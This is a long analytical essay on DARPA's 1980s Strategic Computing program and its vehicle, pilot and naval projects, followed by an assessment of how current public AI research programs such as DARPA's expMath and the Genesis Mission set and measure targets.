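The most useful criticism of the targets came from a Defense Science Board panel that mostly supported them. Its 1984 report, *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies*, called DARPA "absolutely right" to organize the work around three specific problems, but the panel's members could not agree on how soon the applications would be ready. They also noted that a typical laboratory demonstration used 100 rules and could take a day to answer, while a life-or-death military system would need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. They warned that collecting those rules from human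 experts might cost more than everything else combined.

Two panel members went further. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, thought the plan favored "the glamorous and speculative" over what engineers could do. He feared talented young scientists would waste years on problems that were not ready to be solved, and he recommended powerful small computers, which the commercial market was already improving. Robert Everett, president of the MITRE Corporation, thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their own problems more than faster machines. The panel reported in December 1984, about a year after DARPA began spending the money.

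In *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985), the computer scientist Mark Stefik judged the plan "basically sound" but perhaps too tightly scheduled. DARPA had partly anticipated this criticism. It described the timelines as open to change and wrote that it might replace the land vehicle with an underwater one, or the naval system with one for land combat. This flexibility made sense for research and was a concession to Kahn. But the plan had no rule for distinguishing reasonable responses to new knowledge from changes made to avoid admitting a missed target.

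## What Strategic Computing delivered and how it was judged

In August 1984 DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the autonomous land vehicle, the most visible of the plan's three applications. The company put a fiberglass box nine feet wide and ten feet high on an eight-wheeled chassis and filled it with computers. Martin Marietta then had nine months to make the vehicle follow a road at a test site near Denver.

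### The land vehicle's demonstrations

Roland and Shiman describe how the first version of the vehicle navigated. One program looked for the edges of the road in each video picture and calculated a line of points down the middle. Another compared these points with earlier ones and, if they agreed well enough, planned a path. If they did not, it could fill in the next stretch from stored data. A third program drove the vehicle along the path, using a compass and odometers to correct its course. Engineers later added a map and a laser scanner that measured the distance to whatever was ahead.

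| Demonstration | Conditions | Speed and distance |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Paved, mostly straight road; up to a quarter of the way without vision | 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h |
| November 1985 | Straight road, a sharp curve and a T-intersection, then back again; vision required throughout | Required speeds of up to 10 km/h on the straight and 3 km/h on the curve |
| June 1986 | Road, with rebuilt vision software | Probably 10 km/h over 4 km |
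| November 1987 | Road with plastic trash cans as obstacles | Top speed 20 km/h, average 14 km/h, up to 8 km/h around the cans |

The 1986 figures come from the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), which gives the year but not the month. The vehicle passed all four demonstrations, though it behaved erratically in November 1985. It was roughly on schedule. The 1983 plan had called for up to 10 km/h on roads in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990, so the vehicle's top speed still had to quadruple in three years.

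DARPA claimed that the May 1985 run was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before. The claim was fair compared with Stanford's Cart, a 1970s robot that took about five hours to cross 30 meters of a room while avoiding objects. But in 1977 a Japanese laboratory had demonstrated a vehicle that followed roads at up to 30 km/h, using special hardware to track white lines and other features. The land vehicle's first task, following an empty road, was much closer to the Japanese vehicle's task than to the Cart's.

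The cross-country runs were more original. In August 1987 researchers from Hughes, an aerospace company, used the vehicle to make the first autonomous, sensor-guided drive across open country. Over the next year it covered routes of several kilometers at 3.5 to 5 km/h, around gullies, rocks and scrub oak, and completed about three-quarters of its runs. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h. The vehicle could reliably detect only obstacles at least two to three feet high, so the team chose routes without smaller ones, which a scout in unknown country could not have done.

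### How demonstrations displaced research

Under the plan's "pull" approach, the vehicle's needs were supposed to lead universities to develop better vision software. But DARPA signed its vision contracts between January 1985 and 1986, when Martin Marietta was already preparing for demonstrations or holding them. DARPA had also added the May 1985 demonstration at short notice, perhaps with congressional budget hearings in mind. Martin Marietta could not wait for experimental software, so it bought most of its components off the shelf.

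Following a road was much harder than expected. Low autumn sun glittered on pebbles in the tarmac, trucks left dirt on the pavement, and shadows and asphalt patches looked like edges. The University of Maryland supplied a series of road-finding programs. The first sometimes produced a road that folded back under itself. The second treated the ground as perfectly flat, the third handled hills but not curves, and the fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

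In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, engineers ran more than 400 tests. This left little time for university researchers to try out their ideas on the vehicle, which was its other purpose. The vehicle's computers did not run Unix, the operating system most academics used, and Martin Marietta had no connection to the ARPANET, the research network, until at least late 1987. The pressure of the demonstration also encouraged narrow solutions. One contractor could not test its obstacle-avoidance program in a parking lot because the program worked only on roads.

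Carnegie Mellon therefore built its own vehicle, a converted Chevrolet van called Navlab, which began running in 1986 at ten centimeters a second. Its researchers were free to go slowly and fail. They also passed software to Martin Marietta, and in 1987 the land vehicle received Warp, a parallel computer that the program had funded at Carnegie Mellon. Some technology thus moved from the laboratories to the application, but it took about three years.

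On November 6, 1987, the day after the trash-can demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited Denver. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's work but called the program "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, which few researchers wanted to use. The first phase had cost more than $13 million. The army had shown little interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA canceled the vehicle program in April 1988, two years before the vehicle had originally been due to reach 80 km/h.

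Kanade's criticism was sound, but researchers also learned from the demonstrations that different roads and lighting needed different programs, which they had not learned from laboratory pictures. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon still thought so in 1991. Without the outdoor runs, universities could have spent longer refining methods that worked on a few selected images.

Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN exceeded the target of 80 km/h on a road in 1991, only a year late. It used a neural network, a program that adjusts its own numerical settings from examples, in this case examples of a person driving. Strategic Computing had largely ignored neural networks. A German university's vehicle had reached 100 km/h even earlier, but only on the autobahn and without obstacle detection. A speed milestone therefore meant little unless it also specified the type of road and what might be on it.

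### The pilot's associate and the naval systems

Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft each led a team working on the pilot's associate. Each design combined five expert systems, for planning the mission, monitoring the aircraft, assessing the situation, choosing tactics and communicating with the pilot.

In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated flight. The Good Science Project reports that the system handled a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. But it took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight, so a warning that should have taken ten seconds would have taken a minute. The planners expected parallel computers to make it run in real time by about 1990, much as the 1971 study group had counted on a machine faster than any its laboratories owned. McDonnell's system performed poorly.

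Accounts differ on who decided that the project should aim for a system that could fly within three years. According to the Good Science Project, the Air Force was so pleased that it chose this goal itself. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA ordered the change, which shocked Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project. A presidential commission had recommended in 1986 that the agency develop more products for the field. Roland and Shiman's account is probably the better guide to how the change felt to the people doing the work, since it draws on Lizza's own. Either way, the engineers now had to use available computers and safer methods. Officials called the final demonstration in June 1992 an "unqualified success". Lizza considered the program a failure, and no such system had entered operational use by the end of the decade.

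The naval systems did better. DARPA set up a test bed beside the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data the staff received. Officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. By 1987 an expert system called FRESH, which tracked the readiness of ships and helped assign them, could do in 90 minutes what took the staff 15 hours. The Navy used it routinely.

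FRESH was one of five expert systems planned for Pearl Harbor. Work on the second began in August 1987, nearly a year late, and the other three were put off until 1988. Roland and Shiman credit the battle management program with eventually producing two useful systems.

A separate system for warning of threats at sea went on a six-month tour aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986. It showed promise but could not keep up with events. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so the Navy removed the classified facts before returning each version, and they had to improve the knowledge base without seeing those facts.

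The difference between the applications had much to do with their users. The Navy set its own requirements and worked with the developers every day, while DARPA designed the land vehicle for the Army without a request from it. The Navy's task was also easier for a computer. Ship reports arrived as text and numbers, so FRESH did not have to recognize ships in pictures before reasoning about them.

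### Amarel, Schwartz and the budget cuts

By the end of 1985 Cooper, Kahn and Conway had all left DARPA. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher from Rutgers University, took over the computing office that September. He believed in the program but doubted one of its main aims, to build generic systems, such as vision software that would work equally well in a vehicle or a factory. He thought the right method depended on what people knew about a problem, so he encouraged systems designed for particular tasks. In 1986 he merged the office that ran the program's vehicle project with the one that funded the research behind it.

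Money soon became a bigger problem than organization. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985 required automatic cuts to balance the federal budget. President Reagan exempted missile defense and military personnel, so the rest of the Defense Department had to absorb their share. Between January and July 1986, Strategic Computing's funds in Amarel's office fell from $123.5 million to $83.4 million.

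DARPA had planned to spend $545 million on the whole program from 1985 to 1988 but received about $418 million. The part that developed parallel computers lost the most in 1986, and some application projects did not get machines they had been promised. Carnegie Mellon had hoped for as many as five Navlabs but built only one.

Some insiders blame the cuts for the program's disappointments. The cuts are a reasonable explanation for the late computers and canceled prototypes, but they explain the problems with vision less well. Vision researchers lacked a method that could reliably interpret an outdoor scene, and faster computers would not have made the existing methods reliable.

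Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, succeeded Amarel in late 1987 and was much more skeptical of the whole design. He compared the program to a swimmer struggling against the current toward a fixed destination. He thought DARPA had too little money for that and should act like a surfer, waiting for a promising wave and riding it. He believed machine intelligence was possible in principle but needed new ideas that no crash program could guarantee.

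Schwartz visited the laboratories and asked what they had achieved. At Carnegie Mellon, researchers presented three years of measured progress in speech, driving and language, and he told them he saw no new ideas. His office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. He cut funding for expert systems heavily, but he protected speech recognition, where researchers were developing standard tests, and raised Navlab's budget.

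The surfing policy of funding only what was going well made sense for choosing research, but it was incompatible with the 1983 plan. The plan's applications needed vision, expert systems and fast computers together, so a manager who funded only some of these could not deliver the applications.

### From machine intelligence to high-performance computing

Schwartz chose to back parallel computing. Stephen Squires, who ran that part of the program, had two early successes, Warp and the Connection Machine. The Connection Machine, built by the company Thinking Machines, divided its work among as many as 65,536 simple processors. DARPA had funded it largely for AI, but researchers found it was also good at ordinary numerical calculation. By 1988 the second model could sustain 2 to 10 billion arithmetic operations a second on large problems.

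Squires now aimed for a trillion operations per second. In 1989 he wrote a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing that moved machine intelligence, previously a separate level of the program, under software. DARPA never released the plan, but his work became the core of a larger federal program in high-performance computing, which began to take shape in 1990 and aimed at problems such as weather prediction. The National Research Council's 1999 history attributes the shift toward high-performance computing partly to contractors' trouble meeting the AI milestones.

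The later program also kept the 1983 goal of a trillion operations a second, which DARPA had wanted for signal processing by the end of the decade. In late 1996, an Intel machine became the first general-purpose computer to pass a trillion arithmetic operations a second. It filled about 100 cabinets and drew hundreds of kilowatts. The 1983 plan had called for land-vehicle computers that fitted into 15 cubic feet and ran on one kilowatt, so the later program met the speed goal by giving up the size and power limits that made a computer practical for a vehicle.

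DARPA published no annual reports on Strategic Computing after 1988 and never formally explained the program's record to Congress. The program ended on June 30, 1993, and according to Roland and Shiman, only the accountants noticed. The plan's flexibility let DARPA respond to what it learned, but it also let the agency replace a goal it was missing with one it could reach, without reporting how the first had turned out.

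### Verdicts on a billion dollars

Roland obtained the program's accounts through a freedom of information request. They total $1,000,417,775.68 from 1983 to 1993, although the documents do not show whether the money was paid out or only committed. Some secret funds also passed through the budget, and a former DARPA manager estimated that the amounts going in and out were about equal.

Roland and Shiman conclude that the program failed to produce machine intelligence "for want of connection". Good components emerged, but nobody managed to join them into the systems the plan described. They count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long. They argue that DARPA could manage such a program only if the components already existed or were within reach, as they had been for the Apollo moon landings.

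The evidence supports this argument better than it supports "want of connection", because missing inventions seem to have mattered at least as much as missing connections. Contracts in the wrong order, incompatible computers and rapid turnover of managers certainly hurt the land vehicle. But even with better management, its vision system would still have mistaken shadows for edges. Roland and Shiman themselves say that vision research never produced a consistent method and that expert systems could not combine their abilities in one general tool.

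They judge the program's spending much more favorably, and think it was probably as effective as that of any government research program and more effective than most. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) presents the program to a military audience as a warning. Both verdicts can be right, since the first concerns the value of the research and the second concerns the promises used to sell it.

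*Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests judging research and military equipment separately. Scientists judge research by what they cite and choose to work on next, while military equipment has to prove itself in the field. In the field, FRESH succeeded, and the land vehicle and the pilot's associate failed. The program's defenders have their best evidence when it is judged as research.

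Strategic Computing's most visible achievement was in parallel computing, where it turned paper designs into machines that companies sold and scientists used. But most computer programs were very hard to adapt to these machines, and in 1993 congressional auditors criticized DARPA for concentrating on hardware while the software remained primitive. They also confirmed that the agency had not been involved in any major purchase of new machines from rivals of Intel and Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the next year.

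DARPA's chip fabrication service, MOSIS, has a stronger record. It combined designs from many researchers on one silicon wafer, so a university group could get a few experimental chips without paying for a whole production run. MOSIS began before Strategic Computing, but the program helped fund it and brought it more users, so the program deserves only part of the credit. In 1988, DARPA estimated that its funding had supported about 120 master's degrees and 100 doctorates.

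In robotics, the 2002 study by the National Research Council found that road-following speeds rose about 10,000-fold between 1980 and 1989, from meters to tens of kilometers an hour. Over a similar period, onboard computing power rose about 200-fold, from about half a MIPS to 100 MIPS. The tasks were not identical, but the gap between the two increases suggests that better sensors and programs contributed a good deal.

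Roland and Shiman also found that the speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded their 1983 goals. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system recognized 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy, although processing took ten times as long as the speech itself. These were real advances, even though the speech milestones had set no error rate.

### Whether DART repaid the investment

The boldest defense of the spending concerns DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which the 1983 plan did not mention. DART helped military planners revise a large deployment and check whether the available ships and aircraft could carry it out in time. Planners used it in 1990 and 1991, when the United States moved its forces to the Persian Gulf. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), who worked for BBN, SRA and MITRE, documented the system for DARPA in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final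 Functional Description*. BBN had also been a contractor in the 1970s speech program.

People have since claimed that DART paid for AI research, but they disagree about how much of it. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that it justified everything spent on AI during Strategic Computing. In another version, it justified ARPA's entire investment in AI. In the broadest version, it justified all US government spending on the field over 30 years.

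The National Research Council's 1999 history traces the second version to *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (1994), in which the American Association for Artificial Intelligence paraphrased a former director of the agency. Neither the director nor the association was a neutral judge. The report came out of a meeting to help the agency choose which AI research to fund next. Defense budgets were falling, and the Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* warned that the cuts had already reduced AI research.

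By a rough calculation, DART would have had to save about 2,600 airlift missions, or about a tenth of the total, to repay DARPA's AI spending from 1984 to 1988 alone. DARPA spent about $735 million on basic and applied AI research in those five years, according to figures in the National Research Council's history. *Scheduling the 'Operation Desert Storm' airlift* gives the cost of a typical flight mission to the Gulf as $280,000 and the number of missions by August 1991 as more than 25,000, which implies a total cost of about $7 billion.

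Savings on that scale are conceivable in an operation planned in a hurry. DART could also have saved money on shipping, and getting troops into place sooner had a military value that is hard to price. But the Military Airlift Command scheduled its aircraft with a different system, developed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, so an efficient airlift can't be credited entirely to DART. AI research was also only one of the sources DART drew on, although AAAI credits that research with "major contributions".

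DART is therefore good evidence that the research produced something the military needed quickly. The claim about repayment is an official's opinion, because nobody seems to have published a comparison of the deployment's cost with and without DART. DART's benefit came late and was unplanned, so it doesn't show that the original targets were well chosen, though it supports Kahn's view that a broad base of technology would have uses nobody could specify in advance.

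### The Grand Challenges of 2004 and 2005

DARPA returned to the land vehicle's goal with a race. Congress had set a target in 2000 for a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, which the armed forces missed. In March 2004 the agency offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, across 142 miles (229 km) of the Mojave Desert. To win anything, a team's vehicle had to finish within ten hours.

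None of the fifteen teams that qualified finished the course. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went farthest, covering 7.4 miles (12 km), about 5 percent of the course, before it got stuck at the edge of a hairpin bend.

DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005, on a 132-mile (212 km) desert course that began and ended near Primm and included tunnels and a narrow mountain pass. Five of the 23 vehicles completed it, four of them within the time limit. Stanford's Stanley won in 6 hours and 54 minutes, an average of about 31 km/h. All but one of the 23 went farther than Sandstorm had the year before.

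The finishing rule avoided most of the arguments that had followed the 1976 speech test. DARPA chose the course and gave teams the route only about two hours before the start, so nobody could tune a vehicle to the exact task the way Martin Marietta's engineers had on their own track. Nobody could dispute who had won, either. But the rule treated a vehicle that broke down after 130 miles the same as one that never left the start. In 2004 the published distances were more informative than the official result, which was that every team had failed.

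Prizes cost DARPA little. It paid nothing to the competitors in the 2004 race and $2 million to the winner in 2005, compared with more than $13 million for the first phase of the land vehicle. But the teams and their sponsors spent large sums of their own, and they built on decades of publicly funded research. Carnegie Mellon's team, for example, was led by William Whittaker, whose laboratory had converted the van for Navlab.

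Stanley drove itself across rough country for four times the 50 km target in the 1983 plan, which showed that the goal was achievable. But it won in 2005, 13 years after the plan's 1992 milestone for reconnaissance. The plan was wrong about how soon funding could produce this result, which supports Stefik's objection that its schedule was too tight.

The task had also changed. The racing teams received a list of closely spaced GPS coordinates to follow, mostly along desert tracks, while the planners of 1983 had expected a vehicle to choose its own route and find its position by recognizing landmarks. Stanley did not have to scout or avoid an enemy. Its computers used ordinary commercial processors, which were far faster than anything the land vehicle could have carried. Strategic Computing probably made the success come sooner by training people and supporting Navlab, but GPS and cheaper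 computing would have made the problem easier without it.

In January 2026, DARPA (2026) wrote that the promise of the 2005 Grand Challenge "is being fulfilled 20 years later" by RACER, a program that developed software for driving military vehicles off-road. Army engineers had used one of RACER's heavy vehicles in a demonstration at Fort Hood, Texas, three months earlier, 42 years after DARPA first planned an autonomous vehicle for the Army.

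## Targets in public programs that fund frontier AI research today

DARPA's closest current equivalent to the 1971 speech target is in mathematics. In March 2025 the agency invited proposals for a three-year program to build an AI collaborator for professional mathematicians. The solicitation, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), includes numerical thresholds and a schedule of tests. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched that November, is far larger but has a looser aim: to double the productivity of American science within ten years.

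In the 1970s ARPA paid for much of the leading work on connected speech. Private companies now own the strongest AI models, so a company can surpass a public target before the funded teams finish their first year.

### DARPA's target for mathematics

A lemma is a smaller result that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one. For example, one proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers uses the lemma that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result has a prime factor, by the lemma. That factor can't be on the list, because dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. So no finite list contains every prime.

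DARPA thinks mathematics is slow largely because people have to find and prove useful lemmas by hand. It suggested a test in which evaluators remove a lemma from a paper and an AI system has to propose the missing lemma or an equivalent. The system then has to translate the lemma into a programming language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step of a proof. It also has to prove the lemma and explain the proof in ordinary English.

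To succeed, a system must predict and prove lemmas in 90 percent of the test problems. It must also work 100 times faster than a graduate student, so it has half an hour for work that takes the student 50 hours. Evaluators test the systems every six months, which answers Heilmeier's question about midterm and final exams.

DARPA also assigned system development and test design to different teams, and no organization can do both. DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the evaluators use their own data and focus on fully automated systems. This is a large improvement on the 1970s, when each speech team could choose its own task and grammar.

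The threshold is still less exact than it looks because DARPA asked for problems from introductory graduate textbooks, advanced books and research papers but did not fix the proportions. Suppose a system can supply every textbook lemma and half of the lemmas from research papers. It scores 90 percent and passes on a test with 80 textbook lemmas and 20 research lemmas, but scores 60 percent if the proportions are reversed.

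The evaluators also have to decide what counts as an equivalent lemma. Two good proofs of a theorem can use different intermediate results, and a system that finds a new proof shouldn't lose marks for omitting the author's lemmas. The speed requirement is also ambiguous, because DARPA compares the system with "solutions as repeated by a graduate student by hand", and a student who has already read a solution can repeat it much faster than another student could find it.

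DARPA requires a plan for testing the systems on lemmas that are not in their training data. Evaluators will find it hard to check whether a lemma qualifies if a team builds on a commercial model whose maker keeps its training data secret. The safest source of such lemmas is probably a paper that appeared after the model was released.

DARPA selected 13 university-based teams on March 21, 2026, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026). UCLA's $5 million award covers three years. The University of Maryland and MIT received $2.6 million for a joint project, according to Brachfeld's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI* (2026). If the other 11 awards fall between these two, the 13 awards will total about $36 million to $63 million.

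The first test should have taken place by about September 2026, but the program's official page, DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics*, lists no scores.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump's executive order of November 24, 2025 gave the Department of Energy 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* lists the later deadlines: 90 days to identify available computing, 120 days to identify the first data and models, and 240 days to review laboratories where AI could direct experiments. These steps are useful, but an agency can complete all of them without any AI system doing anything new.

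The department was building a shared platform of computers, data and AI models, and the only deadline for a working system was August 21, 2026, 270 days after the order. By then, according to the Federal Register text, the energy secretary had to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" for at least one challenge, subject to available funds. The clause sets no level of performance and requires only an attempt.

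The ten-year aim has a threshold and a date but no agreed measure. Doubling in ten years means growing by about 7 percent a year. Counting papers would be a poor way to measure this growth, because AI makes papers easy to write. The department would also have to subtract the growth that would have happened without the program. If output was already rising by 4 percent a year, it would be 48 percent higher after ten years at that rate.

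Productivity is output divided by input, so it can also rise when spending falls. If Congress halved research budgets and output stayed the same for a few years, measured productivity would double. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Neither side can easily show that its use of the money is better without a measure of what each kind of spending produces.

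In November 2026 the Department of Energy reviewed the first year of the Genesis Mission in *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). It highlighted 297 research projects at 369 institutions, $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners, a first supercomputer, and an increase in the number of challenges from 26 to 33. These are all activities or resources rather than scientific results, which will presumably take longer.

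Some individual projects have firmer goals. GridFM 2.0, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, is meant to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours. That is a capability target, though the department's short description doesn't specify the required accuracy or the computer the system must run on.

| Part of the target | Exponentiating Mathematics | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
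| Task | Propose, formalize, prove and explain missing lemmas | Speed up science across 33 challenges |
| Conditions | Pure mathematics, fully automated, lemmas outside the training data; mix of difficulty left to the evaluators | Vary by project |
| Measure | Share of problems solved, and time compared with a graduate student's | Missing for "productivity and impact" |
| Threshold | 90 percent, and 100 times faster | Double |
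| Date | 36 months, with tests every six months | Ten years, with administrative deadlines in the first 270 days |
| Resources | Separate award for each team; compute allowance missing | Budgets of several agencies, plus $2.5 billion in tools and computing from partners |
| Judge | Separate evaluation teams | Outside judge missing; annual reports to the president |

The reports to the president cover topics such as the platform's readiness, research outputs and the number of participants, according to Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission*. They could become a useful record if the department kept the same measures for ten years. But the department would be reporting on its own program, much as the steering committee of the 1970s speech program did.

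*The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) points out that the order could not provide new money, so the full plan depended partly on Congress. This limited what the order could fix in 2025. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the mission had become a $5 billion effort with contributions from several agencies. A sponsor has good reason to leave thresholds open while it doesn't know its budget, but less reason once it has the money.

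### What company models proved in 2026

DARPA asked its evaluators to cover three fields of mathematics and named a famous problem in each: the Navier–Stokes equations, the Riemann hypothesis, and whether P equals NP. All three are Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. DARPA did not ask any team to solve them. When DARPA selected New York University that spring, NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics* still listed the first two among problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve.

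OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than six months after DARPA picked its teams. The equations describe how fluids flow, which was Lighthill's subject, and the problem was whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI published a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof within 88 hours.

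On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns how regularly prime numbers are spread out. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper.

DARPA's program manager, Patrick Shafto, had expected such results later. His February 2026 talk, *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, included a timeline that seems to put the "Millennium prize age" in 2027 or 2028. DARPA had also argued in its solicitation that mathematics needed advances "beyond statistical approaches in current language models". Claude is a language model, so the Riemann proof counts against that view, although Lean's strict checking was also important. DARPA's target remained valid despite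 the mistake because it let teams use any method.

These proofs do not show that a company model would pass DARPA's test, because a company can try many problems and announce only the ones it solves, while DARPA wants success on 90 percent of problems that somebody else chose. For example, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI agent solved nine of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which is an impressive result but a success rate of 2.5 percent. Open problems are much harder than reconstructing a lemma from a finished paper, however, and a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis would probably do very well on most textbook lemmas.

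The Riemann proof fits the last part of DARPA's task least well, because that part requires the system to explain its proof in ordinary language. Reading Alpöge's code at one line per second, without a break, would take 197 days. Shafto's talk had listed translating code back into usable mathematics as one of four unsolved challenges. But OpenAI published a written account of its Navier–Stokes proof along with the code, so companies were also working on this part.

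Mathematicians who maintain Lean and its main library expressed full confidence in the Riemann proof, according to News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician's Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026). The Clay Institute called the proof historic but withheld the prize. Its rules also require mathematicians to understand a proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). The two judgments are compatible because the first concerns whether the proof is correct and the second whether it has met the prize's conditions. Clay's decision is easier to defend because it wrote those conditions before anyone could know how they would affect this result.

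The company results have probably made DARPA's evaluation teams more valuable and some of its system-building work less valuable. Companies have the money and a commercial reason to build stronger mathematical models, but much less reason to publish a fair failure rate. The University of California, Irvine and the University of Southern California have a $2.6 million DARPA award that covers the same three fields and is probably part of this program. Spill's *UC Irvine, USC receive $2.6 million DARPA grant* describes the award's purpose as measuring AI's effect on mathematical discovery as well as its accuracy. The effect on discovery would still need to be measured even if companies solved many famous problems.

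### Baseline models and compute allowances

DARPA did not specify a baseline model in its mathematics solicitation, and the Genesis Mission's ten-year aim does not include one either. A baseline is a system that evaluators run on the same test for comparison, such as an ordinary commercial model without the funded team's additions. Baselines matter because a team that builds on a commercial model can improve its score just by switching to the next version.

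Suppose a team scores 92 percent in 2028, when a commercial model alone scores 89 percent on the same problems. The team meets the accuracy target, but its own work adds three points. Another team scores 70 percent in 2026, when the commercial model scores 40 percent, and misses the target even though its work adds 30 points. DARPA could distinguish these cases at little extra cost by publishing both scores at every test.

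The baseline would have to be a model that evaluators can run. DARPA's teams must submit their complete software about a month before each test, but the agency cannot require a company to submit an unreleased model. The mathematicians behind First Proof, a separate benchmark, found some first-round solutions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much of the work the AI had done. According to Harvard FAS, they ran the second round themselves with human referees and turned down offers to test the most advanced internal models. This made the results easier to trust, but they came from weaker systems than the best that existed.

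DARPA also set no compute allowance like the 100 MIPS clause of 1971. The mathematics program measures solution time, which a team can shorten by running more agents at once. OpenAI's 10,000 agents took less than four days on Navier–Stokes. If all of them ran throughout, they used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work by a single agent.

Suppose a graduate student takes 200 hours to work through a set of problems, so the system's limit is two hours. A team that runs 1,000 agents for two hours meets the limit but uses ten times as many working hours as the student. This may still be worth the money, because an hour of an agent's time can cost much less than an hour of a student's, but a sponsor can't judge that without knowing the cost.

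A limit in dollars per problem would be easier to apply today than a count of instructions, since companies usually charge for the use of their models and rarely disclose how much computation the models use. Chaudhuri puts the agent's cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. A simpler agent, which alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean, solved the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones, so counting solved problems alone would not have shown a difference between the two designs.

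The sponsor would also have to count failed attempts. If the better agent spent $300 on each of the 353 problems, it cost about $106,000 in all, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine solutions. Because computing prices fall, the sponsor would also need to state which year's prices a dollar limit uses. Otherwise, $300 might buy several times as much computation in 2028 as in 2026.

### The case for looser goals

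Fixed targets have a serious weakness in AI research, because the field changes so quickly that they can be out of date before work begins. DARPA opened the solicitation for its Exponentiating Mathematics program in March 2025 and chose the teams more than a year later, so the target was more than a year old when they started. The agency can shorten part of that delay. For a related program on communication between AI agents, DARPA's *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026) allowed ten weeks from announcement to final proposals, compared with 19 for Exponentiating Mathematics. But even a recent target can turn out to be too easy.

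A fixed target can also measure the wrong thing. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, by the Dutch mathematicians Brune and van Erven (2026), draws on an argument by Terence Tao, a member of UCLA's DARPA team. Correct proofs of hard results used to be scarce, so the profession rewarded people for finding them. But solving problems was always a proxy for deeper goals, such as insight and new concepts. Now that AI can supply proofs in abundance, a sponsor that pays only for solved problems could get many solutions and very little understanding.

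DARPA partly agrees, stating in its solicitation that improved understanding, not technical correctness alone, drives mathematics forward. Yet a system that quickly supplies lemmas nobody finds interesting would meet both of the agency's thresholds. DARPA could ask mathematicians to rate how useful the lemmas are for other problems, but such ratings would be slower and more subjective than a percentage. Researchers who knew the scoring rules would also have less reason to pursue an odd idea that might take five years to work.

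Kahn made a similar case in the 1980s when he compared research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, and his argument applies to much of the Genesis Mission. The department is building computers and collecting data for hundreds of projects, and it can't know which will matter most. It added seven challenges in the first year, and a rigid list from January 2026 might have kept it from funding a better idea in June.

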